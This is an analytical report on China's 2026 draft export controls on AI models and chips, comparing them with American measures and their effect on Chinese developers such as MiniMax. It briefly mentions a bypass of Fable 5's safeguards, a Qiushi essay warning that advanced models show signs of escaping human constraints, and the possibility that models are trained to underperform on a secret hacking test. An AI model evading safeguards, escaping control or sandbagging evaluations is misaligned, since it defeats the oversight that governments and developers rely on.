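By then the commerce ministry was holding its talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The talks covered both open and closed models, according to the Reuters report of 7 July, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two of the three sources said any limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence, and restricting who could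 fund AI start-ups.

Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported more specific proposals, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. Officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the best Chinese models but still let them use the models online. They also asked companies whether to bar foreign firms such as Qualcomm and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from producing advanced chips to Chinese designs. Another proposal was to supervise foreign acquisitions more closely, especially of companies that develop AI agents.

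### What survived of the tiered system?

The July news became linked with a "tiered" system that would keep the strongest models in China. The ministry may never have proposed one. Reuters could not find out how the restrictions would work, and mentioned the tiers only as a hint, from a roundtable of legal experts in May. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court convened the meeting. There Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers:

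1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier open-source technology would have to pass a security assessment and would face real export controls.
3. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits.

The October draft also has three classes, but the ministries assign models to them differently. The table compares the draft with the ideas from the roundtable and the July reports.

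| Idea | In the October draft? |
|---|---|
| Filing for basic open-source technology | No, most of it stays free |
| Security assessment before a frontier model's release | Only an automatic licence |
| Keeping the most sensitive models in China | Partly, but the ban on models depends on training data |
| Stopping foreigners from downloading the best weights | No |
| Keeping online access open | Yes |
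| Limits on sending training data abroad | None reported, though the data can determine a model's class |
| Barring foreign factories from making advanced Chinese-designed chips | No, such orders can get an automatic licence |
| Closer control of foreign acquisitions | Yes, through registration and the agent entries |
| Treating leaks as a national security offence | No |
| Limits on who can fund AI start-ups | No |

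The top tier changed most between Chen's proposal and the draft. Chen's proposal could have kept a model in China because of its capabilities, while the draft would let a developer that used only ordinary web data publish even the world's best language model, as long as it obtained the automatic licence.

Companies may have contributed to this by warning regulators, as TechRepublic reports, that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad. But the comparison can't show how far officials retreated, because nobody outside the talks knows which ideas they seriously intended to adopt. Two of the missing ideas, on leaks and on funding, would not belong in a list of technologies anyway and could still appear in other rules.

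### The TikTok precedent

Beijing had used the Catalogue in a dispute over a technology company before. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the interested buyers. Two weeks later, on 28 August, the commerce and science ministries revised the Catalogue for the first time since 2008. The revision took effect at once and restricted exports of technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis, which plainly described the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. The next day Xinhua quoted a trade professor who advised ByteDance to consider suspending its sale talks.

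The listing still allowed a sale, but ByteDance needed a licence to hand over the algorithm, the part of TikTok that buyers wanted most. ByteDance applied for one that September, but American courts blocked Trump's ban on the app and President Biden dropped it in 2021, so the application never determined whether a sale went ahead. When Washington pressed for a sale again in 2023, China's commerce ministry pointed out that a sale would involve exporting technology and need its permission.

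In September 2025 the two governments agreed on the outline of a deal in which ByteDance would license the algorithm instead of selling it. The deal closed in January 2026. A new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American app, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

The listing gave Beijing a veto for more than five years and helped ByteDance keep ownership of the algorithm, but it didn't stop TikTok from growing abroad. If the ministries finalised the 2026 draft, they would gain the same kind of veto over the sale of a company like Manus. In 2020 they changed the list in the middle of a sale and allowed no time for comments on the final text, whereas the 2026 draft came out two months after Manus had abandoned its sale, and the public had a month to respond.

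### Keeping technology and companies in China

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wanted to keep technology and companies in China. The *Financial Times* report was mainly about this aim, and its headline, as the Hoover Institution lists it, referred to "ways to stop west acquiring its advanced technologies and star start-ups". The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports* attributes the same aim to two people involved. Chinese analysts similarly told Global Times in October that regular updates were necessary to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

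Many details of the draft also fit this explanation. The interim rules cover changes of ownership and control, which is how Manus would have passed to Meta. The thresholds for agents concern planning, teamwork and tool use, so they describe a product like Manus much better than a chatbot. The chip entries cover designs rather than finished chips, and online access stays unrestricted.

Beijing can object to the foreign sale of a start-up and still welcome the release of a model, because a sale transfers more than a release does. Published weights let anyone, including Meta, run and adapt a developer's best model, but they reveal little about how to train the next one. The developer keeps the training data, the records of failed experiments, the software for large clusters and the engineers, all of which a foreign buyer of the whole company would get.

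The size and rank tests are harder to explain this way. If officials cared only about companies and know-how, they could have left weights out of the draft.

One possible reason for the timing is that China's leaders loosen control of technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong, a cycle described in a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They regulated internet companies harshly from 2020, when China seemed to lead in uses of AI such as facial recognition, and became more lenient after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was in language models. The analysts in Global Times made a similar argument, saying that China used to depend on foreign technology and now also exports its own.

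But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. The lenient treatment of open models would make sense if Beijing felt strong enough to guard its technology but still needed help from developers abroad.

### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing can also offer to lift export controls in return for concessions. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. It suspended them within weeks, after Xi met Trump.

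The timing of the AI draft can be read the same way. It came soon after Xi's visit to the United States, which led to an agreement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Rong writes more directly than any official that a legal list of controlled technologies gives China bargaining chips in international negotiations on AI governance.

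After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Beijing also faced American accusations that the company had built the model by training it on the answers of leading American models, a method called distillation. Washington threatened investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry denied the claim and said that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the October draft could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies.

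The draft is a weak threat, though. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out in July that curbs could raise costs for the many American businesses that depend on cheap Chinese AI. Those businesses mostly use downloaded weights or an API, and the October draft would still allow both. The solar entries might give Beijing more leverage, since Chinese companies lead the world in making solar panels and foreign factories want their methods.

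Officials had been working on the list since the first half of the year, so it doesn't look like a quick response to the September diplomacy either. They may well have timed its publication with Washington in mind. If the ministries loosen or delay the final list in return for an American concession, as they did with rare earths, that would support this interpretation.

### Fear of dangerous AI

Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Two of Reuters' sources said in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about this ability and about Washington using the model against China. The Catalogue can't protect China from an American model, so this fear is a better argument for building a Chinese equivalent than for the controls. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, has publicly called for building one.

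Chinese developers were not far behind, however. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) rates Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. A Chinese company might soon publish a model that criminals or foreign spies could use against Chinese targets. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), by the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, describes Beijing as torn between this danger and its open-source strategy. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China thinks officials wanted a power like Washington's to control the release of dangerous tools. American policy can't be the whole explanation, because the legal experts discussed their tiers in May, before Washington restricted Mythos in June.

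In a November essay in *Qiushi*, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing also wrote that criminals had used AI in 2026 to attack water and electricity systems in several cities, and open-source tools to mass-produce fake content. The *Qiushi* website republished the passage on escaping models on 27 November.

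A warning like this in the party's leading theory journal is good evidence that some senior people take the danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the October draft, since the essay appeared a month after the draft and doesn't mention it. Qing brings up export controls only to criticise "certain countries" for imposing them unilaterally and splitting the global supply chain. Qing's proposed remedies include sharing safety tools as open source and starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief.

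The draft also suggests that this fear had limited influence. Among the known AI entries, only the two on cybersecurity directly target a dangerous ability. Cheung and Wang report that the scholar Huang Li had proposed a stricter design, with a list of models whose weights nobody could publish. The list would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

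Some people in the industry doubt that published weights pose much of a threat to China. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This is a reasonable argument about large campaigns, but a criminal can rent a server for a few days to attack one hospital. Zhipu also has a commercial interest in publishing its models.

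### Finding out what companies export

The best explanation for the interim registration is that officials wanted information, which the spokesperson gave as one of its purposes. After Manus and other AI start-ups moved abroad, officials investigated whether they had broken export control law, according to Reuters. With registration, officials should learn of such transfers beforehand.

The duty is also broader than a check on technology shipments. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said it could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and company mergers, particularly in biopharmaceuticals, according to China Money Network. The ministries probably wanted to do more than warn companies about future controls, since they could have done that by publishing the draft and waiting.

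Chinese regulators have used a register this way before. Rules that took effect in 2022 required companies to register their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, officials learned from this which information was useful and which interventions were technically possible, and later adapted the register for generative AI. The commerce ministry could similarly learn how many exports each threshold would catch, and adjust the thresholds before finalising the list.

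This motive explains little of the draft beyond the registration. Officials who only wanted to know about exports would not need to ban any.

### Why did officials protect open source?

When Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, he urged other governments to stay open and share the benefits of innovation, and to be alert to risk and keep AI safe and controllable. At the conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a way to help poorer countries catch up. Free models are a large part of what China can offer these countries. An export ban on the best weights three months later would have embarrassed Xi and made the offer look unreliable.

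China also has practical reasons to favour open models. Cheung and Wang argue that open models partly make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve them at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model once they have its weights, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia's software. Banks, government offices and the military can run an open model on their own computers, so no foreign supplier can cut off their access.

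There is a diplomatic benefit too. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. That may be optimistic, since a foreign developer can download a model and ignore those standards and rules.

Beijing supports open source but also wants some control over it. China Policy, a research firm, cites a *Qiushi* report from May 2026 that praised open source as a way to "concentrate collective force". The firm argues that officials now want to govern a system that works because it is international and lightly governed. The automatic licence for open releases is an example of this tension.

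Moonshot's behaviour in July suggests that developers did not expect a ban soon. On 21 July, the *Financial Times* reported that officials might stop foreigners from downloading the best Chinese weights. Six days later, Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 online, a day ahead of schedule.

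## How do the Chinese rules compare with American controls on AI models?

Yuyuan Tantian's contrast between the two countries fits an American rule that Washington abandoned in May 2025, but it describes American practice in 2026 poorly. In summer 2026, American officials held back the newest models of two companies, one through a private letter that applied equally to allies and rivals, and the other through an informal request. China's draft has clearer public criteria than current American practice and does not restrict online access. But it also favours some countries, and it uses the same compute threshold as the abandoned American rule.

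*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, described the American arrangement as a "de facto AI model licensing system" three days before the Chinese ministries published their draft. The US government had published its rules less than two years earlier, but the Trump administration had still not published its framework for advanced models. Outsiders therefore did not know which models the framework covered, or whether a developer could still share them with other governments.

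### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it covered chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. Chinese officials had easy access to the details. CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, translated the main parts in May 2025, and a copy is on a commerce ministry server.

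Under the BIS rule, according to CCID's translation, a developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose compute because it is a reasonable proxy for capability. It did not control models trained with less compute because their weights were already on computers worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models. Operations used in later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the threshold. Published accounts of the Chinese draft do not make clear whether it counts them too.

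BIS exempted open weights, reasoning that developers were guarding the most advanced weights closely anyway. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the control would have narrowed as open models improved. China's top-ten test will not narrow in this way, because some models will always rank in the top ten.

The rule sorted destinations into three groups:

- **Eighteen favoured places besides the United States**, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive controlled weights under a licence exception if they met its conditions.
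- **Countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau.** China and Russia are in this group, and the strict existing rules on chips stayed in place for them.
- **Everywhere else.** A local company needed a licence for controlled weights, but a company based in a favoured country could send them to its own sites there under the exception.

BIS said that, in forming these groups, it had looked at whether a government prevented advanced technology from leaking and whether local companies would use AI to support shared security interests. Alliance membership alone was not enough, so Poland and Portugal did not make the first list even though both are in NATO.

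For chips, BIS combined the country groups with technical limits. A buyer in the third group could get the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without an ordinary licence. A company that passed a security review could install up to roughly 40,000 in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The department said the framework would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Some lawyers write that BIS then rescinded the rule, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Chris McGuire also told the ChinaTalk podcast in 2026 that the Biden-era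 model controls existed but the administration was not enforcing them. The control on weights may therefore still be in the regulations, but it seems never to have stopped an export.

Officials later drafted a different rule for chips that would have sorted projects by size. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks. For purchases above 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The requirement would have applied worldwide, which one former Biden official criticised as too broad. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. The draft was closer to the objective measures that Yuyuan Tantian presents as China's approach, although the investment condition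 was plainly political.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose early partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

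Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off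 for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, Freifeld of Reuters reported. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation behind that reason applies to a defined set of countries. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country, including Canada.

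The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. If Anthropic was right, Washington was denying foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese developer.

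On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government, DW reported.

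OpenAI had a milder experience. It launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, limited access to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. The government then cleared a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July.

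In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system but that together they do. After the Anthropic letter, refusing a "voluntary" request would be risky for a developer. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports this part of its argument. Still, "system" seems too generous, because a licensing system normally has an application form, criteria and a deadline, and the public has seen none of these. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but they were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

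English-language headlines said DeepSeek and MiniMax had won "approval", although the published Chinese rules describe only a registration. The American process that OpenAI went through was voluntary on paper, but the result looks much more like an approval than the Chinese registration does.

### The two systems side by side

The table compares the Chinese draft with both American approaches. The last column covers only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases and the June order.

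| | Chinese draft, October 2026 | Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | American practice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials control | Transfer of restricted models and other listed technology out of China | Transfer of closed models' weights | Foreigners' access to two models, and the launch of a third |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten, with separate data rules | 10^26 operations | Classified hacking test |
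| Open weights | Automatic licence for a restricted model's first release | Exempt | No published rule |
| Online access | Free | Free | Licence needed for Anthropic's two models until 30 June |
| Destinations | One set of rules, with easier terms for some countries | Three groups | All foreign nationals alike |
| Legal form | Public list | Public regulation | Executive order, private letter and request |
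| Published criteria | Yes, some of them vague | Yes | No |
| Time to clear | Almost at once for an automatic licence, up to 45 working days for a full one | Never tested | 18 days for Anthropic, 13 for OpenAI |

Online access is the most important difference for ordinary users. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign company can keep calling a restricted model through an API because the weights stay in China. American officials had long taken a similar view of software. According to Mayer Brown, BIS wrote in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

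The government could answer that a model is different because users can copy some of its ability by collecting its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet American rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question for this order.

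However, the Anthropic letter was an emergency measure, while the Chinese draft is a standing list. Beijing also has emergency powers under the Foreign Trade Law. A fair comparison would have to include how Chinese officials respond when a model frightens them, but they have not yet faced a public case like Fable 5.

The account's contrast works best for private transfers of weights. Suppose a telecom company wants to run a closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, on its own servers. Under the 2025 framework, an American developer could have supplied a German company without a licence if both met the conditions, but would have needed a licence to supply a Brazilian one. Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need a full licence in both cases, and the published rules do not distinguish between Germany and Brazil. The reviewing officials might still treat the two differently, since they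 consider trade policy and national security and know where the model is going.

The two systems are more alike when a developer runs a model on its own servers abroad. The US framework would have let an American company do this without a licence in most of the world, and the Chinese draft offers an automatic licence where the risk is controllable.

**Open weights** would face slightly more paperwork in China than in the United States, because a Chinese developer would need an automatic licence before publishing a restricted model. American export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can already obtain, and the 2025 framework required nothing for open weights. Washington would also find it harder than Beijing to tighten the rules. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government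 only a narrow path to regulating open weights. China's ministries are unlikely to face a comparable challenge in court. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

The 2025 American framework would have reached further than the Chinese rules, a difference that Yuyuan Tantian did not mention, although it would have helped its case. The framework would have covered weights trained outside the United States if the developer used certain chips under American control, as well as transfers from one foreign country to another. The Chinese ministry's test is whether technology moves from inside China to outside.

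China also does better at publishing its criteria, at least compared with American practice in 2026. Chinese developers can look up two of the three model thresholds and check their own figures against them, and they had a month to object to them. American developers have to ask the government whether their models are covered. Anthropic learned of its licence requirement on the day it took effect, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

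The secret American test has one advantage over the Chinese thresholds for large models, because it measures a dangerous ability directly. The US government has a reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on it, but that doesn't explain why it has to hide the procedure too.

The speed of the two countries' reviews is hard to compare. American officials let Anthropic's models back after the company changed its safeguards, whereas the published accounts of DeepSeek and MiniMax mention only formalities. A Chinese developer that needs a full licence could wait several times as long as Anthropic did.

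### The coalition of democracies

Yuyuan Tantian's second American example comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. This would isolate the worst adversaries, who would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

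The account accurately summarizes the plan's points about supply chains, recruiting other countries and isolating rivals, but it omits the offer to share the benefits, including with former adversaries who give up the contest. That offer makes the plan less exclusive, though it would hardly appeal to the Chinese government, which would have to accept defeat first.

The restrictions in Amodei's plan mainly cover chips and chipmaking equipment, and do little to regulate who may use a finished model. The plan is also not American policy. The nearest official equivalent is the American AI Exports Program, which invited companies to propose complete packages of chips, models and applications for sale abroad from April 2026. According to Fudan University, a senior commerce official said its purpose was to export American AI "to allies around the world". Beijing's easier export terms for members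 of the World AI Cooperation Organization have a similar aim, since both governments want friendly countries to build on their technology.

### Is the account's contrast fair?

American export law regulates acts rather than technology, as China's is said to do. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers, and the 2025 framework would have let a developer train any model at home. American law defines these acts more broadly than Chinese law, since showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

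The United States also uses technical measures in its controls. The number 10^26 was already in an American executive order on AI in October 2023, more than a year before the framework, and the Chinese ministries very likely took it from American rules. Since January 2026, American officials have considered certain chips for China case by case if they fall below set levels of processing performance and memory speed. This policy sorts by both country and technical measure, which the account's two categories do not allow for.

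China's own rules are less neutral than Yuyuan Tantian suggests. They favor countries that belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a criterion based on membership rather than a technical measure such as FLOP. The ban on agents for sensitive state uses depends on whom the technology serves. Outside AI, Beijing has openly singled out countries. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, and it suspended the ban only after a trade truce in November 2025.

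The account is right that American controls on advanced chips differ by country and that the draft Catalogue has no blacklist of destinations. A comparison with the Fable 5 order, which cut off customers in allied countries without warning or published criteria, would have been stronger. It would have supported a claim that China's rules are more predictable, but it would also have weakened the account's suggestion that Washington favors its allies.

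## What changed for Chinese developers and users abroad?

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register before they export any technology on the draft list. Users abroad lost nothing they already had. The news of 22 October did not change the rules, but it showed that two companies had registered in less than a week. At least one very large Chinese model has been released with downloadable weights since then. It is still uncertain whether developers will keep publishing their best models, and commercial pressure may affect that decision as much as the new rules.

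### Before and after the two dates

A developer that sells only apps or API access from servers in China probably doesn't have to do anything new. One that publishes weights or licenses a model privately must now complete a form before each export, if the draft covers the model. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025*, the company updated its main text model twice in the last quarter of 2025, with M2 and M2.1, and released M2.5 in February 2026. At that pace, it could have to register a new flagship model about every two months.

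This is a small burden for an open release. Private customers could have a harder time if the ministries adopt the draft, because a full licence can take 45 working days, about as long as M2 and M2.1 each remained MiniMax's newest main model.

The legal position did not change between 21 and 23 October. Any developer could already log in to the commerce ministry's system and register. The new information in Yuyuan Tantian's post was that the system worked, at least for two prominent companies, and that officials were content for the public to know that models were still going abroad. This was probably more useful to foreign customers, who can't see into the system, than to Chinese developers, who can try it themselves.

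Foreigners who use a model through an app or an API could carry on as before. A company that had already downloaded a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro could also keep using it under the same licence.

However, a downloaded model loses much of its value once better ones appear. Daily token use of MiniMax's M2 series was more than six times as high in February 2026 as in December. The company was already growing quickly, but a jump that large around a new release suggests that customers want the latest version. The important question for most users is therefore whether the new rules will let them get the next model.

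### How much did MiniMax have at stake?

MiniMax earned $79.0 million in 2025, of which $57.7 million, or 73%, came from outside mainland China. That figure includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so it slightly overstates the foreign share. In 2024 MiniMax earned $30.5 million, 70% of it from outside the mainland. DeepSeek has no stock market listing and publishes no comparable accounts.

Revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded revenue for all of 2025. The table combines figures from the annual report and TechNode's *MiniMax's enterprise AI and open-platform revenue jumps 703% in H1* (2026).

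| | 2025, full year | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|
| Apps and other consumer products | $53.1 million (67%) | $42.6 million (37%) |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | $26.0 million (33%) | $73.9 million (63%) |
| Total | $79.0 million | $116.5 million |

If the foreign share stayed at 73%, MiniMax earned about $85 million abroad in those six months.

The draft would not affect most of this income. Foreigners can keep using consumer products such as Talkie and Hailuo without an export licence. Open Platform is the service through which businesses and other developers use MiniMax's models, mostly through an API. Its name does not refer to open weights. Any private licences that involve handing over weights would presumably fall under the same heading, but the accounts don't list them separately. Such licences brought in at most $26.0 million in 2025, and probably far less.

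Registration still mattered to MiniMax because free releases bring in paying customers. After the company published M2, the model topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. It also became the first Chinese model to process more than 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, an American service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. A developer who tries the free model may later pay MiniMax to run it. If MiniMax had to stop publishing weights, it would lose this advertising and eventually the revenue it brings in.

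MiniMax's losses also made a setback abroad hard to absorb. Its adjusted loss for 2025 was $250.9 million, more than three times its revenue, though it held about $1.05 billion in cash and similar assets at year-end.

### How widely do foreigners use Chinese open models?

There seems to be no reliable recent figure for the whole market. The available numbers each measure something different:

- **Users.** MiniMax had served more than 236 million people in over 200 countries and regions by the end of 2025, along with 214,000 business customers and developers. These are cumulative totals, so they include people who tried an app once and left. They also include users in China.
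- **Downloads.** The industry ministry's total of more than 10 billion includes downloads in China, and automated systems often download the same model many times.
- **Tokens.** OpenRouter publishes how much text each model processes for its customers. MiniMax reported that M2.5 topped these rankings soon after its release in February 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models to save money, however, and the figures leave out companies that run a model on their own servers.

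The last gap is serious because a bank that downloads a model to keep its data private counts in the statistics as one download and no tokens, even if thousands of employees use the model every day.

A study that OpenRouter published with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025 found that Chinese open models had processed about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens over the previous year, and nearly 30% in some weeks, up from about 1% in late 2024. Both Chinese and American companies have replaced their main models several times since the study, so these figures are too old to show how dependent foreign users were by the time of the draft.

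Price is a large part of the attraction. According to MiniMax, M2.5 costs one dollar an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens a second. At that rate, an agent running all year would cost $8,760. The annual report also claims that $10,000 would pay for four agents for a year, which doesn't fit the hourly price. If a customer lost access to the model and had to pay five times as much for a replacement, the same agent would cost $43,800 a year. The increase would matter a lot to a small company running dozens of agents, but hardly at all to one that uses a chatbot for occasional questions.

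### What happened to the companies' shares?

MiniMax's shares fell after the draft came out and jumped after news of its registration, but other events explain much of both moves. Zhipu, MiniMax's closest rival listed in Hong Kong, is a useful comparison because it had not announced a registration.

| Date | MiniMax | Zhipu | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October, the day before the draft | Down more than 10% | Down more than 10% | During trading |
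| 20 October | Down more than 6% | Down more than 5% | During trading |
| 23 October, the day after the post | Up 16.7% | Up 8.3% | At the close |
| 27 October | Up more than 4% | Up more than 10% | Early trading |
| 30 October | Down more than 6% | Down more than 10% | During trading |
| 16 November | Down more than 15% | Down more than 11% | Early trading |
| 25 November | Down more than 8% | Down more than 10% | During trading |

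Most of these figures come from news flashes during the day, so they can't be added up to give the change over the whole period.

The Hong Kong market was closed on the Monday after the draft came out, so investors' first full trading day to react was Tuesday 20 October. Both companies' shares fell that day, Yicai reported, but they had fallen more on 15 October, before the draft was public, according to Eastmoney's *Hong Kong Large-Model Stocks Fall* (2026). The Hang Seng index, which tracks Hong Kong's largest companies, also lost more than 4% that week, its worst since late June, according to Now Finance's *Hang Seng Regains 23,000 as MiniMax Jumps 16%* (2026).

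On the morning of 22 October, MiniMax's shares fell below HK$165, the price of its January IPO. Now Finance asked in a headline whether the AI bubble was about to burst. Yuyuan Tantian published its post late that night.

After the registration, MiniMax closed at HK$187.60 on 23 October and Zhipu at HK$499 (Zeng, 2026, *Hong Kong Stocks Finally Rebound*). The exact percentages in the table come from JRJ's *Hong Kong Market Close* (2026). MiniMax's percentage gain was about twice Zhipu's, which suggests that about half of it was specific to MiniMax. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the news, because investors may also have bought Zhipu expecting it to get through the same procedure. MiniMax had also just fallen sharply, and shares often rebound more after a large fall.

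The timing of MiniMax's gain suggests that the registration explains only part of it. In the morning, the shares rose nearly 5%, which Now Finance linked to the news. The rest of the gain came later, as the wider market recovered from its early losses. The Thai news agency InfoQuest attributed the market's recovery to bargain hunting, and reported that worries about the cost of AI investment were still holding down technology shares.

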